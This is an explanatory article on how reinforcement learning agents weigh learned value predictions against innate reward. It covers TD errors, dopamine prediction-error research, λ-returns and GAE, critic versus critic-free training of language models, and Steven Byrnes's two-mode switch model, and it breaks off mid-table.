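# How reinforcement learning agents weigh learned value predictions against innate reward

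## Rewards, value predictions and the conflict between them

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn what to do from a signal of how well things are going. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a chess program. It acts, its surroundings change, and at each moment it receives a single number, the reward, which is high when something good is happening and negative when something bad is. The agent has to learn by trying actions and repeating those that tend to bring reward, because nobody tells it which action was right.

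Most agents of this kind also learn to predict reward, and they come to rely heavily on the prediction because they must act before they see the consequences. But a prediction can be wrong or out of date, and it then conflicts with the agent's innate reward signal, which a fixed, unlearned circuit computes. An agent with both needs a rule, explicit or not, for how much weight to give each. This rule is called arbitration.

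### Reward, return and value

In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans. Its designer gives it a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. At any moment it can search for cans, which drains the battery, wait for people to bring them, or recharge. Recharging brings no reward. A robot that maximized only its next reward would never recharge, since waiting always gives at least as much right away.

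So the goal has to be something longer-sighted than reward. The usual choice is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can on the next step counts as 1, a can on the step after that as 0.9, and a can on the eleventh step as about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

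An agent can't know its return in advance, so it estimates it. A value function, written V(s), gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and then behaves as it usually does. Reward and value often differ. The charging dock has a reward of zero but a high value, because a charged robot goes on to find a lot of cans. Reward is more basic, because without rewards there would be nothing to predict, but a sensible agent uses value to choose its actions.

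Many designs have two learned parts, an actor and a critic. The actor selects actions, using a probability for each action available in each state. The critic holds the value function and provides the evaluations from which the actor learns.

### The temporal difference error

The critic could learn by waiting until the end and comparing its forecast with the actual return, but this is slow. Suppose a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip and after 25 minutes is stuck in a jam, with what looks like another 25 to go. The driver can tell before reaching home that the first forecast was poor, because the new forecast for the whole trip is 50 minutes.

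Temporal difference (TD) learning turns this into arithmetic. After each step the agent computes the TD error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is what the critic predicted before the step. The first two are the better-informed estimate available after it: the reward r that has just arrived, plus the discounted value of the new state s′. Suppose the critic had put the old state at 5, the step brought no reward, and the critic puts the new state at 6. With γ = 0.9,

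δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4

The new estimate of the old state's value is slightly higher than the critic's previous estimate, so the prediction error δ, the difference between them, is positive. The critic then moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. If that fraction (the learning rate) is 0.1 and δ is 0.4, V(s) rises from 5 to 5.04. The actor uses the same δ to adjust its behaviour, making the action just taken more likely in that state if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

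No reward arrived in this example, so the error came entirely from the difference between two of the critic's own predictions. Mathematicians have shown that estimates corrected by later estimates still converge on the true values, at least in the simple case where the agent's behaviour stays fixed, the critic keeps a separate entry for every state, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. (Some methods, including the λ-return, blend this one-step correction with corrections that wait more steps.) The r in the formula ties the predictions to the rewards the agent actually receives. Had the same step brought a reward of −3, the error would have been −2.6.

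### What "innate" means

For an artificial agent, someone writes a reward function, which is code that takes in what happened and outputs a number, such as +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing, or the points scored in a video game. This code stays the same as the agent learns.

An animal receives no external score, so its rewards have to come from circuits in its own brain, which evolved to register things like pain, taste and hunger. These circuits sit mostly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, old structures deep under the cortex. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes them using a model by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns within a lifetime and a mostly hardwired part that sets what the first part should learn. On this account, survival and having offspring could not serve as the rewards because they come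 far too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals instead evolved to find more immediate things rewarding, such as food and warmth, and less obvious ones such as play.

The hardwired part of the brain also processes sensory information itself. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual structure, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Asterisk also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that these regions contain detailed instructions shaped by evolution, though a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute. "Hardwired" is a matter of degree, since these regions can still change somewhat throughout life.

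The formula simplifies reward to a single number, r. An animal's brain is unlikely to hold such a number in any one place, so r is better read as shorthand for the combined effect of many circuits, each evaluating a different aspect of the body's state.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The TD error was first used to model animal learning and to train computers. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found it, or something very like it, in the brain, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts. Wolfram Schultz had spent years recording from single dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain of macaques. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly or when a cue that predicted reward appeared. These neurons did not react to a reward that the monkey fully expected, and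 they fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

The formula gives this pattern. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, a light comes on one step before it, and there is no discounting. Before learning, the critic predicts 0, so the juice produces δ = 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1, and the juice produces δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light is still unexpected, so the error of 1 now occurs when it comes on. If the juice doesn't come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

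Other laboratories have found the pattern across species and recording methods, but individual cells show it less consistently than the textbook picture suggests. In the healthy comparison rats of *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), 13 of 44 dopamine neurons changed their firing significantly when extra reward arrived, and 7 of 44 did when expected reward was missing. The population as a whole still shifted in the predicted directions.

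Recordings show only a correlation. Better evidence that dopamine contributes to learning comes from an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a cue predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first, as expected if learning requires a prediction error and the error is already zero. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons with light, which was enough to restore learning about the second cue. In later work, silencing the neurons mimicked a negative error.

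Researchers disagree sharply about how closely the activity of dopamine neurons matches TD learning. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, still holds that these neurons code errors in the prediction of subjective reward value, meaning what a reward is worth to the particular animal. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that some predictions of TD learning fail in experiments. They also argue that the usual models implausibly assume an animal has an internal clock for each cue before it has learned anything about that cue. In their model, the sense of timing is learned.

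There are also dopamine neurons that behave quite differently from the classic ones, depending on where they project. And there is evidence of dopamine at work where no reward is in play. Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, conclude that dopamine is critical to learning about events that aren't rewarding at all. If so, reward error is one instance of a broader error signal. (Costa is also one of the two authors of the 2026 review, which expects the TD account to end up either much improved or abandoned, so the review is not a view from nowhere.)

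The review reports that when experimenters make a particular reward less valuable to an animal, the dopamine response to it shrinks immediately. A critic of the kind described above can revise a stored prediction only after new experience. Part of the drop might come from a change in the innate signal rather than in the stored prediction, but its speed is still hard to explain with the simple theory.

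### A cue that changes its meaning

Suppose a tone has always come just before an animal gets a mouthful of unpleasantly salty water. The animal's innate circuits score each mouthful at −5, so the critic learns to value the tone at −5. Then the animal's body runs short of salt, and the same mouthful would now score +5. (Experimenters have done something very similar with rats.) What should the animal do when it next hears the tone?

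Nothing is in the animal's mouth yet, so there is no reward. The critic still outputs −5, but that number doesn't include the reason for it, which was salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem detect that the body needs salt, but those circuits have no innate information about tones. Settling the matter requires knowing both that the tone predicts salt and that the body needs it, and those two facts are stored in different places.

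An animal that learned only by TD error would revise the tone's value slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first mouthful in the new bodily state gives an error of 10 and raises the value from −5 to −4. The second raises it to −3.1, and the value turns positive only at the seventh. This assumes the animal takes the mouthfuls, but one that runs from the tone may never get the first.

Always ranking innate signals above learned predictions fails in some ordinary situations, and so does the reverse. If the innate signal always took priority, the can-collecting robot would never recharge, and nobody would sit through a visit to the dentist, where pain is a reason to leave and only a learned prediction gives a reason to stay. Innate signals are mostly reliable about the present but give no information about next week. Learned predictions cover more of the future, but they go out of date, so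 an agent that always followed them would also make mistakes.

### Training the predictor and driving behaviour

When the prediction and the innate signal disagree, asking which one wins can mean asking which one the critic's next estimate moves towards during training, or which one determines what the agent does now. These two questions can have different answers.

The standard actor-critic design keeps innate reward separate from learned value predictions. Reward enters the TD error, which adjusts the critic and the actor. The actor picks each action from probabilities shaped by past errors, and the reward for that action arrives only afterwards, so it can influence only later actions.

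In animals, innate circuits also run reflexes, which have to work from birth, before the animal has learned any predictions. A hand jerks back from a hot pan whatever the critic predicted, and the pain separately trains the critic's predictions about pans. Either effect could in principle occur without the other. The salt-starved animal might approach the tone because its need temporarily controls its behaviour, while the stored value of −5 stays unchanged and guides behaviour again once the body has enough salt. Or the prediction itself might have changed. An observer can't tell which happened just by watching the animal approach the tone.

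The debate about dopamine involves the same ambiguity. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region that many of the classic neurons supply, climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A simple TD error should stay flat during the approach. Some researchers interpret this ramp as a signal of value or motivation that drives present behaviour by keeping the animal going. Others, as Dudhabhate and Costa note, still treat dopamine as an error signal used for learning, and explain the ramp by assuming that value rises more and more steeply as the animal nears the goal.

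The main proposals for arbitration differ on both questions. Textbook actor-critic learning adds the reward to the discounted next prediction and trains on the sum. Byrnes proposes an innate switch that either accepts the learned prediction as correct (defer-to-predictor mode) or ignores it and outputs its own value (override mode). Models based on bodily need recalculate an outcome's value from the body's current state, so a learned value can change before the agent experiences the outcome again. Other models gate or weight the competing signals by their relevance to the current situation or their past reliability.

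## Textbook actor-critic: reward and prediction are added

The standard actor-critic design adds innate reward and learned prediction at every step rather than switching between them. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), the sum in the TD error. This target is just the discounted prediction when a step brings no reward, and just the reward on the last step of an episode, when there is nothing left to predict. On other steps, a large reward outweighs a small prediction because it is the larger number. On this view, an agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for overruling its critic.

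The best argument for the design is that the critic's mistakes shrink with experience. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each of the critic's estimates is off by at most 10. The reward in the target is real, so any error in the target comes from V(s′), which counts at only nine tenths. Averaged over the possible next steps, the target is therefore off by at most 9. Once the critic has moved all its estimates to their targets, its worst error is 9. After another round it is 8.1, and after 44 rounds it is below 0.1. (If the critic is a neural network without a separate entry for each state, correcting one estimate disturbs others, and the guarantee is gone.)

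### Bootstrapping, bias and variance

Bootstrapping means correcting one estimate towards a target that contains another of the learner's own estimates. It lets the learner update without waiting for the outcome, but it introduces bias. As long as V(s′) is wrong, the target is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the error.

Suppose an agent always passes through the same three states and then stops. Every reward is 0, there is no discounting, and the critic's initial estimates for the three states are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The true value of each state is 0, but one-step TD learning at first raises the first estimate because the second is higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate climbs from 0.2 to about 0.48 over nine runs before it starts to fall, and it is still about 0.05 after fifty. The critic's error eventually fades, but the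 actor learns from it in the meantime.

The alternative, called the Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the end of the episode and train on the actual return. In this example, the first estimate would start to fall on the first run and be below 0.08 after nine. Actual returns don't have this kind of bias, but they have variance. Suppose an agent wins a reward of 1 on half its runs and nothing on the rest. The true value is 0.5, so every return misses it by 0.5. Averaging about 100 runs brings the typical error down to 0.05. Long episodes usually make the variance worse, because the return also reflects later choices and chance events unrelated to the action being evaluated.

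### How λ sets the critic's share

Between the two extremes the agent can count a few real rewards and then let the critic estimate the rest. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, call the result an n-step return. Starting from state s₀, it is

Gₙ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

In the three-state example, G₁ is 0.9, the critic's estimate for the second state. G₂ is 0.3, and G₃ is 0 because the episode is over by then, so G₃ includes only real rewards.

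No single n is best in every task, so the λ-return averages all of them. It uses a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, and gives Gₙ a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The final return, which contains no prediction, takes whatever weight remains. For three steps this gives

λ-return = (1 − λ)G₁ + (1 − λ)λG₂ + λ²G₃

With λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the λ-return is 0.525.

To train the actor, the agent needs to know how much better an action turned out than the critic had expected. This difference is the advantage. One way to estimate it is to subtract V(s₀) from the λ-return, which is what John Schulman and colleagues proposed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Their estimate, usually shortened to GAE, has a convenient form. Write δ₀, δ₁ and so on for the TD errors at successive steps. Adding the first two, with the second discounted,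 gives

δ₀ + γδ₁ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

The two V(s₁) terms cancel, which leaves G₂ − V(s₀). In the same way, any n-step return minus V(s₀) is a sum of the first n TD errors. The error δ₁ appears in every n-step return except the first, and those have a combined weight of λ. The error δ₂ appears in all but the first two, with a combined weight of λ². So the whole average reduces to

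A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

In the example the TD errors are 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, then 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, then 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The first action's advantage depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Sum of weighted TD errors | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.075 | +0.325 |
| 1 | 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 | −0.2 |

The rewards and the critic are the same in all three rows. At λ = 0, training makes the first action more likely, only because the critic assigns the next state a value of 0.9. At λ = 1, training makes it less likely, because the critic predicted 0.2 and the agent received no reward. The effect reverses at a λ of about 0.83.

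Even at λ = 1, the agent still subtracts the critic's estimate V(s₀). This estimate does not depend on the action the agent then takes, so an error in it adds noise to the actor's updates but does not bias them. The bias comes from the later predictions, and λ controls how much those count. λ is therefore the closest thing in the textbook design to an arbitration rule, although it governs only what the agent learns, and the designer usually fixes it in advance.

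### Language models with and without a critic

Much of the recent evidence on how much to rely on a critic comes from training language models. The state is the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward is typically 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Earlier tokens all earn 0, so only a critic can indicate how well an answer is going before it is complete.

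Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the actor, was long the usual method. It trains a critic alongside the language model and computes advantages with GAE. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1, has no critic. It compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards.) Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens of sound reasoning that come before a mistake. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

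The group average is a rough estimate of value, but only for the starting point. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. It also cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic for bootstrapping.

GRPO appealed to people largely because they had trouble with critics. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With plain PPO, it scored only 5.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its answers became much shorter. They traced the failure to two faults in the critic's training.

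The first fault was the critic's starting point, which was usually a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Reward models give unfinished text a low score, so the critic's estimates rose as an answer went on. When an estimate rises without any reward, the TD error is positive. These errors added up to a large advantage for the earliest tokens, so training favoured short answers. The second fault was setting λ to 0.95. A reward then reaches a token 100 places earlier at only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its size, so the critic's targets for early tokens came almost entirely from its own predictions.

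VC-PPO, the repaired version, first trains the critic alone on real outcomes. It then trains the critic with λ = 1 and the actor with a slightly lower λ. With the critic's λ held at 1, the AIME score was 34.3 with an actor λ of 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99 and 29.4 with 1. The actor therefore did best with some bootstrapping, although the critic needed to learn from real outcomes.

About six weeks later Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the actor's λ depend on the length of the answer:

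λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

Here L is the number of tokens and α is a constant set to 0.05. An answer of 100 tokens gets a λ of 0.8, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998. VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, but 45 with a fixed λ and only 11 without the critic's separate early training. The fairest comparison is with DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, which scored 50. VAPO also had an extra term training the model to imitate its own correct answers, but it still scored 54 without that term. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) accepts these results but raises theoretical doubts, including about how accurate a value function can be in long reasoning.

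Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that the usual critic is the wrong kind of network because it outputs a number after a fixed amount of computation, while working out whether a half-finished solution will succeed may take many steps of reasoning. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one model's success, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate. Their own critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, improved with size. Each round of training with it takes about 2.1 times as much computation as with standard PPO.

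They also tried GPT-5 as a critic, without special training. Its mean squared error was 0.129, against 0.051 for their much smaller trained critic. This is probably because a value function has to predict how well a particular actor will do from the current state, and a model that is strong at math may misjudge how often a weaker one will finish the problem.

Training agents on long tasks with tools gives a practical reason to bring back the critic. Some attempts take far longer than others, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest one in each group. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train on one attempt per task as soon as it finishes, and use a critic to predict the expected score. They update the critic twice for each update of the actor. Results got worse when they replaced the critic with the average of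 the last eight rewards on the same problem. Their method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

These are the main scores, each against GRPO or an improved version of it:

| Work | Test | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 48.8 | 38.9 |
| *VAPO* | AIME 2024 | 60.4 | 50 |
| Shan and colleagues | Average of six mathematics tests | 51.9 | 50.2 |
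| Hou and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 29.8 | 27.0 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the models and training data differ between rows. All the scores come from teams presenting a new critic method, and one result suggests treating them with some caution. VC-PPO beat GRPO by about ten points in its developers' own test, but when Shan and colleagues ran both on a smaller model, the scores were 50.39 and 50.22.

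Other repairs are simpler. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, noticed that critics predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 when every reward was either 0 or 1. Forcing predictions into that range made training stable. With this and a few other changes, using one answer per problem matched or beat a group method that used sixteen, for the same total number of answers. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that problems with unusually noisy rewards can dominate the critic's training, and gives them less weight. Together with two other fixes, this improved on plain PPO's scores by a relative margin of about 15% in coding, 2% in mathematics and 9% in search tasks.

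### When a critic is worth having

The most careful comparison so far suggests that both camps are right under different conditions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts behind each update. A larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias untouched. They approximate how closely an update points in the right direction, where 1 is perfect, as

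c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν (nu) measures the noise, and c is the ceiling that bias imposes. Suppose a critic-based method has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, while a critic-free one has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. The critic-based method is ahead with a batch of 100 attempts, at 0.42 to 0.27, but behind with 10,000, at 0.60 to 0.86.

The training runs mostly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, and GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and above. For command-line agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The command-line results rest on one training run per setting. PPO with light bootstrapping usually matched GRPO even in large batches, but PPO with heavy bootstrapping usually fell behind.

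The critic helped more on longer tasks. In a simple simulated pendulum task with heavy bootstrapping, GRPO overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 steps, but only at 65,536 when they had 200. With the command-line agents, one critic-based run took an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match a GRPO run that took 342, but at the largest batch size GRPO did equally well with 18 to 29% less computation.

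If the right amount of bootstrapping depends on the critic, it makes sense to adjust that amount as the critic improves. VAPO's formula does this only indirectly, because it uses the answer's length rather than the critic's accuracy. It keeps the final reward's direct weight on the first token nearly constant at e^(−1/α), however long the answer is. At VAPO's setting, that weight is about two in a billion. Hou and colleagues use the same formula with α = 1.5, which raises it to about a half.

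Other methods respond more directly to the critic's quality. Wei and colleagues describe EVPO and Tether. EVPO chooses between a learned estimate and a group average based on how much of the variation in returns the critic explains, while Tether mixes the two. *Li2SAO* (2026) uses group averages while the critic is still untrained, then switches to GAE. Before that change, its critic-based method did better than GRPO on agent tasks but worse on single-answer reasoning. *SPO++* (2026) describes V0.5, which combines a general-purpose model's forecast with a few fresh attempts.

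All such methods need an accurate measure of the critic's reliability, and it is easy to get a misleading one. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets that contained its own earlier predictions (λ = 0.99). The critic soon appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its targets because it had become good at predicting its own output, yet training remained unstable. Its accuracy against actual outcomes would have been a much better guide.

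### What operates after training

Many finished systems run without rewards or a critic's predictions. The critic produces advantages for training, so developers can discard it afterwards. This allows Qi and colleagues to show the critic the reference answer, which the language model is never given. When someone later asks the model a question, it picks tokens from its learned probabilities, with no critic evaluating the text and no checking program returning a reward. Rewards and predictions still affect what the model does, but only through the changes they made to the actor during training. The fact that a trained actor keeps acting with zero reward also matters to the argument about where motivation comes from.

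Unlike agents that act without searching, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, uses its value function before every move. It tries out sequences of moves in a learned model of the game. For each sequence, it adds the rewards it expects along the way to the value it predicts at the end, much as in an n-step return. The rewards in this sum are therefore predictions too. The real score arrives only after the move, and it changes the program's later behaviour only if the program is still learning. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of the game built in, so when its search reached the end of a game, it used the actual result. Whether a fixed signal operates at run time thus depends on the program's design.

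An animal learns all its life, and its innate circuits keep responding to pain and hunger while it acts, so it has no such division between training and use.

### Rewards that depend on the body

No setting of λ would help the salt-deprived animal that hears the tone. A low λ relies on the critic's other estimates and a high λ relies on rewards the animal received, but both come from a time when salty water was unpleasant.

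A designer could make the body's condition part of the state, so that the critic has one value for the tone when salt is plentiful and another when it is scarce. The formulas would still hold, and the critic would learn both values correctly after enough experience of both conditions. But an animal that is short of salt for the first time has no experience of scarcity. A critic that stores a separate value for each condition would start from an arbitrary number, and a neural network would probably carry over something close to the old value of −5.

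Language models are a poor test of this weakness because the checking program gives a correct answer the same reward on the thousandth attempt as on the first. Their critics must be updated as the actor changes, but not because the criterion for success has changed. Byrnes's model changes the sum by using a value function that predicts the next override instead of total future reward. It also includes separate predictions of bodily events such as tasting salt.

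## The two-mode circuit: an innate switch over a learned predictor

Byrnes's model replaces the addition in the TD error with an innate switch, and the predictor learns from whichever value the switch selects. He describes it in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, a 2022 post last revised in June 2026. He thinks the brain contains dozens to hundreds of copies of this circuit to control involuntary reactions such as goosebumps, and another copy that serves as the critic.

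### Predicting a fraction of a second ahead

The basic component is a short-term predictor, a learned circuit that predicts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. For example, a golfer who often hears "Fore!" half a second before being hit in the face by a ball soon starts to flinch at the shout. The predictor behind the flinch has two inputs. One is the context, which includes anything that might help, such as sights, sounds and thoughts. The other is the supervisor, the signal that the predictor is learning to anticipate, which here comes from being hit. The predictor's output is an early version of that signal, and it triggers the flinch.

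The learning rule can be very simple. In Byrnes's minimal version, the circuit strengthens the connections from any context signals that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does. Irrelevant signals do no harm, because their connections stay weak. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because each mistake comes with the correct answer. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever the correct answer is clear in hindsight. For example, once a ball has hit you, it's clear that you should have flinched half a second earlier.

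An innate circuit could also trigger flinches, for instance whenever a shape in view grows quickly, and an animal can have both systems. The innate system works from birth, while the learned one can respond to things no ancestor encountered, such as the low ceiling of a particular room, and to learned concepts such as "I'm playing golf". Genes can't wire a reflex to the concept of golf because each brain's learning determines which neurons represent it.

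### Closing the loop

A short-term predictor looks only a moment ahead. Byrnes turns it into a long-term predictor by letting its output return to it as the supervisor. His example is the production of digestive enzymes, which are more useful if they are ready before the food arrives. (He chose the example for convenience and says he knows nothing about real digestive enzymes.)

The predictor's output is a suggested rate of production. It goes to an innate circuit containing a two-way switch, which follows three rules:

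1. Most of the time, the switch stays in defer-to-predictor mode. The body makes enzymes at the suggested rate, and the same number returns to the predictor as the correct answer.
2. If the animal is eating and doesn't have enough enzymes, the switch goes to override mode, and the innate circuit orders production whatever the predictor's output.
3. If the innate circuit has been calling for enzymes for a long time and the animal still isn't eating, the switch also goes to override mode, this time with an order to stop.

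The signal that flips the switch is either on or off, while all the other signals can vary smoothly. Every part of the circuit runs all the time.

The textbook sum only trains the predictor, but the switch's output also controls the body. The innate switch therefore determines both what the body does now and what the predictor learns.

### What the predictor learns in each mode

Write P for the predictor's output. At each moment, learning moves the output of 0.3 seconds ago towards the supervisor's present value. In override mode that value is a number R from the innate circuit, so the error is

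δ = R − P(0.3 seconds ago)

In defer-to-predictor mode the supervisor is the predictor's own present output, so the error is

δ = P(now) − P(0.3 seconds ago)

The second formula is the TD error with no reward and no discounting, so it is zero whenever the output holds steady. If the output rises from 3 to 7 because the animal smells food, the 7 becomes the training target for the prediction made a moment earlier. The 3 is never a target for the later prediction, so learning doesn't pull the predictor back toward 3 after better information has arrived.

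With enough experience, these two kinds of correction make the predictor output the next override well in advance. Suppose an animal hears footsteps, smells food, sees the bowl and takes a mouthful, each 0.3 seconds after the last. The mouthful always triggers an override of 10. All outputs start at 0 and, to keep the arithmetic easy, each correction closes the whole gap.

| | Output at footsteps | Output at smell | Output at bowl |
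|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first meal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one meal | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After two meals | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After three meals | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After the third meal no errors remain, so learning stops. If overrides are unpredictable, the output settles near their average. For example, if the bowl leads to an override of 10 nine times out of ten and an override of 0 otherwise, the output at the sight of the bowl settles at about 9. The body then makes slightly too little enzyme in advance, and the innate circuit makes up the rest once food is in the mouth.

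Byrnes imagines an ancient worm digging in the seabed, where the context can stay almost the same for minutes at a time. In defer-to-predictor mode, the worm's predictor receives its own output as its training signal, so there is no error to learn from. Only overrides change the predictor, and they keep changing it until the upward and downward corrections balance.

Byrnes finds a human case in *Feeling Great*, a book by David Burns. As a high school student with a fear of heights, Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder while his drama teacher waited below. He was terrified for more than ten minutes. Then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. In Byrnes's explanation, the context stayed the same, so the fear predictors kept producing the same output and receiving it back as correct. Eventually an innate circuit that limits long, draining states of alarm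 overrode the predictors and reset Burns's body to calm, which gave them an error to learn from.

With a textbook critic that uses discounting, the fear would instead start to fade at once, and would fade gradually. If the critic predicts −10 and nothing bad happens, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = +1. The sudden ending therefore fits the switch better, but the evidence is one man's memory of his school days. In the 2024 version of his post, Byrnes admitted that his interpretation felt like "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believed it.

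### Learning about lunch in one step

In the table above, the prediction moves back only one step per meal, which is a well-known weakness of TD learning. At 0.3 seconds per step, an animal would need 2,000 lunches to learn to anticipate lunch ten minutes ahead. Byrnes estimates that the same process would take about ten million vacations for a vacation planned a month in advance.

He answers that the context includes thoughts, and some thoughts last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite. If the output depends on that idea through a single connection, the override at the first bite changes that connection, so one lunch can be enough to change the output whenever the idea is present.

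This makes the predictor fast, but it requires another part of the brain to learn the concept of getting lunch, keep it active for ten minutes and activate it again on the next occasion. An animal that couldn't do this would learn as slowly as the table suggests. A textbook critic would also benefit from lasting thoughts, so quick learning about distant events isn't evidence for the switch in particular.

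Thoughts also change for irrelevant reasons. Byrnes imagines doing math homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone alarm reminds him to leave for an appointment. The usual rule would move the value of the square-root idea towards the value of the appointment, although the appointment is no evidence about the math. So in June 2026 he added learning-rate modulation to the model, in which the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments. He calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". He thinks people need something like this to return to a partly finished plan, because otherwise the plan's value would drift towards that of whatever interrupted it.

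The addition requires the brain to distinguish an interruption from relevant news. A phone call about an appointment should not change the value of going to lunch, but a call saying the restaurant has closed should lower it. Byrnes suggests that a generalized orienting reflex, which turns attention to something new, can trigger the pause. But both calls would attract attention, so the reflex alone doesn't explain why the brain should learn from only one of them.

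### Valence on the way upstairs

In the copy of the circuit that acts as the critic, the signal is valence, which either keeps a thought or plan going or discards it. The predictor outputs the valence guess, and the switch outputs the actual valence.

Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on a cozy sweater that is upstairs. The walk takes 30 seconds, or about 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds. During the walk, the innate circuits that respond to warmth and soft fabric get no input. The switch therefore stays in defer-to-predictor mode, and a valence guess of, say, +5 becomes an actual valence of +5. Positive valence keeps a plan going, so the person keeps climbing. When the person puts the sweater on, the pleasure produces an override. If the sweater were damp and the override were −2, the idea of fetching it would have a lower valence next time.

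Byrnes's use of "reward" may confuse readers who know reinforcement learning. A textbook reward covers a single step. In the 2024 version, Byrnes uses the word to mean the correct value for the present moment, which should reflect the animal's future prospects as well as its current state. An override therefore completely replaces the prediction, and nothing needs to be added to the override.

### The next override or the sum of rewards

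The two designs give different predictions when there is more than one reward. If a path brings a reward of +2 and later one of +4, with no discounting, the values are:

| Moment | Sum of future rewards | Next override |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 |
| Between the two rewards | 4 | 4 |

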